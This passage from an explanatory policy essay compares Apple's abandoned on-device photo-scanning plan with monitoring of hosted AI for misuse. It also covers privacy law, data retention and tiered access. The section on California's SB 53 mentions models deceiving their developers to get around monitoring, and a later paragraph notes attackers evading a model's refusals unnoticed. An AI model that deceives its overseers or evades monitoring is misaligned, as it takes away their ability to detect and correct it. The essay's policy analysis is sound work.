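2. It compared the fingerprint with an encrypted list. The comparison hid the result from the phone, which attached an encrypted voucher to the photo.
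3. Apple could open the vouchers only if an account had about 30 matches.
4. A person at Apple then checked the matching images before closing the account and reporting it.

Secret sharing enforced the threshold. In a simpler system with a threshold of two and a secret key of 5, the phone picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 2x, and each matching photo carries one point on that line. The first match gives Apple the point (1, 7), which is consistent with any possible key. The second gives (2, 9), and only one line passes through both points, so Apple can calculate the key. Apple's version used a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

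Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. It also planned to use only fingerprints that at least two child-safety organisations in different countries had supplied, so that no single government could add to the list. Apple would have learned much less about innocent users than a company that scans every photo on its servers.

In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), fourteen security researchers argued against the idea, mainly because it put a search tool on a device that holds people's private lives. Apple limited the search to photos being uploaded to iCloud, but this limit was only a policy, and a government could demand that Apple search other files or look for other images. Users couldn't check which images were on the list because it was encrypted. The scanner would also be on every phone, where attackers could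 study it to learn how to avoid detection or make harmless pictures match.

Part of this happened within two weeks of the announcement, when developers extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and made different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that a second check on its servers would catch such images. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. If users turn that on, Apple can't search their iCloud photos for abuse images.

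The comparison with hosted AI is imperfect. Apple would have searched the user's own property, while users send an AI company requests for its machines to carry out. The company has more responsibility for an attack that its model helps to write than for a photo it stores. It can also keep its monitor on its own servers, where attackers can't take it apart.

Apple's system also had the advantage of looking for copies of particular images, so a human reviewer could say definitely whether a match was correct. An AI misuse monitor has to judge new text, and two experts may disagree about a question on pathogens, so no provider could honestly promise a false alarm rate of one in a trillion.

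The precedent applies most directly when a provider sells an AI service on the promise that it cannot read customers' data, then adds a monitor. Like Apple, the provider asks customers to believe that a program with access to everything will report only a few things. The proposal that users run a safety filter on their own devices and prove that a prompt passed is even closer to Apple's design.

### What the law requires

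The GDPR, the European data-protection law, does not ban misuse monitoring, but it limits the use of personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. A provider that could catch the same attacks from a few saved scores would find it hard to justify keeping a month of text. It has a better case for keeping the text if it can show that some attacks emerge only over weeks. The same principle affects who may read the conversations. According to Constantin, The Next Web reported in September 2026 that contractors were reading real ChatGPT chats.

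Under American law, as de Mello Barreto (2025) explains in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, online services must report child sexual abuse material that they find but have no duty to look for it. Courts have accepted this arrangement because the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and a company that chooses to search its own service is not acting for the government. A law that compelled AI companies to search every chat would be much easier to challenge.

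A duty that covers only what a company finds gives the company a reason not to look. De Mello Barreto warns that AI companies might adopt local models or homomorphic encryption partly to avoid knowing. One alternative is to make them keep records, as American banks must. The Supreme Court upheld the banking rules in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to get the records. But chats reveal more than bank statements, and in 2018 the Court gave phone location data stronger protection because it reveals so much.

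De Mello Barreto therefore suggests limits on any compulsory scheme. Software would scan only for defined catastrophic risks, companies would delete the data after a set period, and police could not use it for other offences. Users could sue if someone misused their data.

California's approach involves less monitoring of users. SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer can comply by monitoring its models, though it can report only the deception it detects.

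Retained chats can also end up in lawsuits unrelated to safety. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not cover customers with zero data retention (ZDR), since OpenAI had no stored text to preserve for them. If a provider starts keeping text to catch attackers, all its customers lose this protection.

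### More monitoring for more dangerous abilities

Tiered access is a compromise in which users accept more monitoring to use more dangerous abilities. Anyone could use a weak model privately. To use a model that can find serious software flaws, users might have to pass an identity check and accept monitoring across requests. The provider might reserve the most dangerous abilities for a few organisations that defend important networks. Anthropic applied a version of this in June 2026, when it required data retention only for its most capable models.

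A tier that covers a whole model includes many people who have no interest in its dangerous abilities. The lawyer with the merger agreement may want the best model because it reads contracts carefully, and will never ask it to attack a network. A provider could instead offer two versions of the same model. The private one would refuse anything close to cyberattacks or biological weapons, and customers who needed help with those subjects would use the monitored one. The private version would also refuse some legitimate questions from chemists. Attackers could try to get around its refusals without anyone noticing, so the provider would have to rely on those refusals more than it does now.

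Critics object that criminals can go elsewhere. De Mello Barreto recommends that companies report misuse to a central body, because a user banned by one company can move to another. This would make it harder to switch between hosted services, but it would also require companies to share information about suspected users across the industry. It would not stop someone from misusing an open model at home. Ansari found commercial technology already in use for 15 of 20 ways of governing AI after training, but judged none of the 20 adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself.

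The strength of this objection depends on how far open models lag behind the best hosted ones. Suppose open models become able to find a certain kind of software flaw eight months after the best hosted model. During those eight months, monitoring makes the ability harder to misuse, and defenders can use the hosted model to find and repair the flaws first. After that, a determined attacker no longer needs the monitored service, and its honest customers give up privacy for much less benefit.

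Many crimes don't require the best model. A fraudster who needs a convincing email can already use an open model, so closely monitoring hosted models for fraud mostly catches careless people. There are many of them, and catching them has some value, but it is a weaker reason to store everyone's text than preventing a new kind of attack on a hospital.

This suggests a provider should review its tiers as open models improve and end the extra monitoring for abilities that have become widely available. Without such a rule, tiered access could turn into what Marlinspike fears. The provider could justify monitoring each new model because it would be the most dangerous so far, and would have no particular reason to stop monitoring the old ones.
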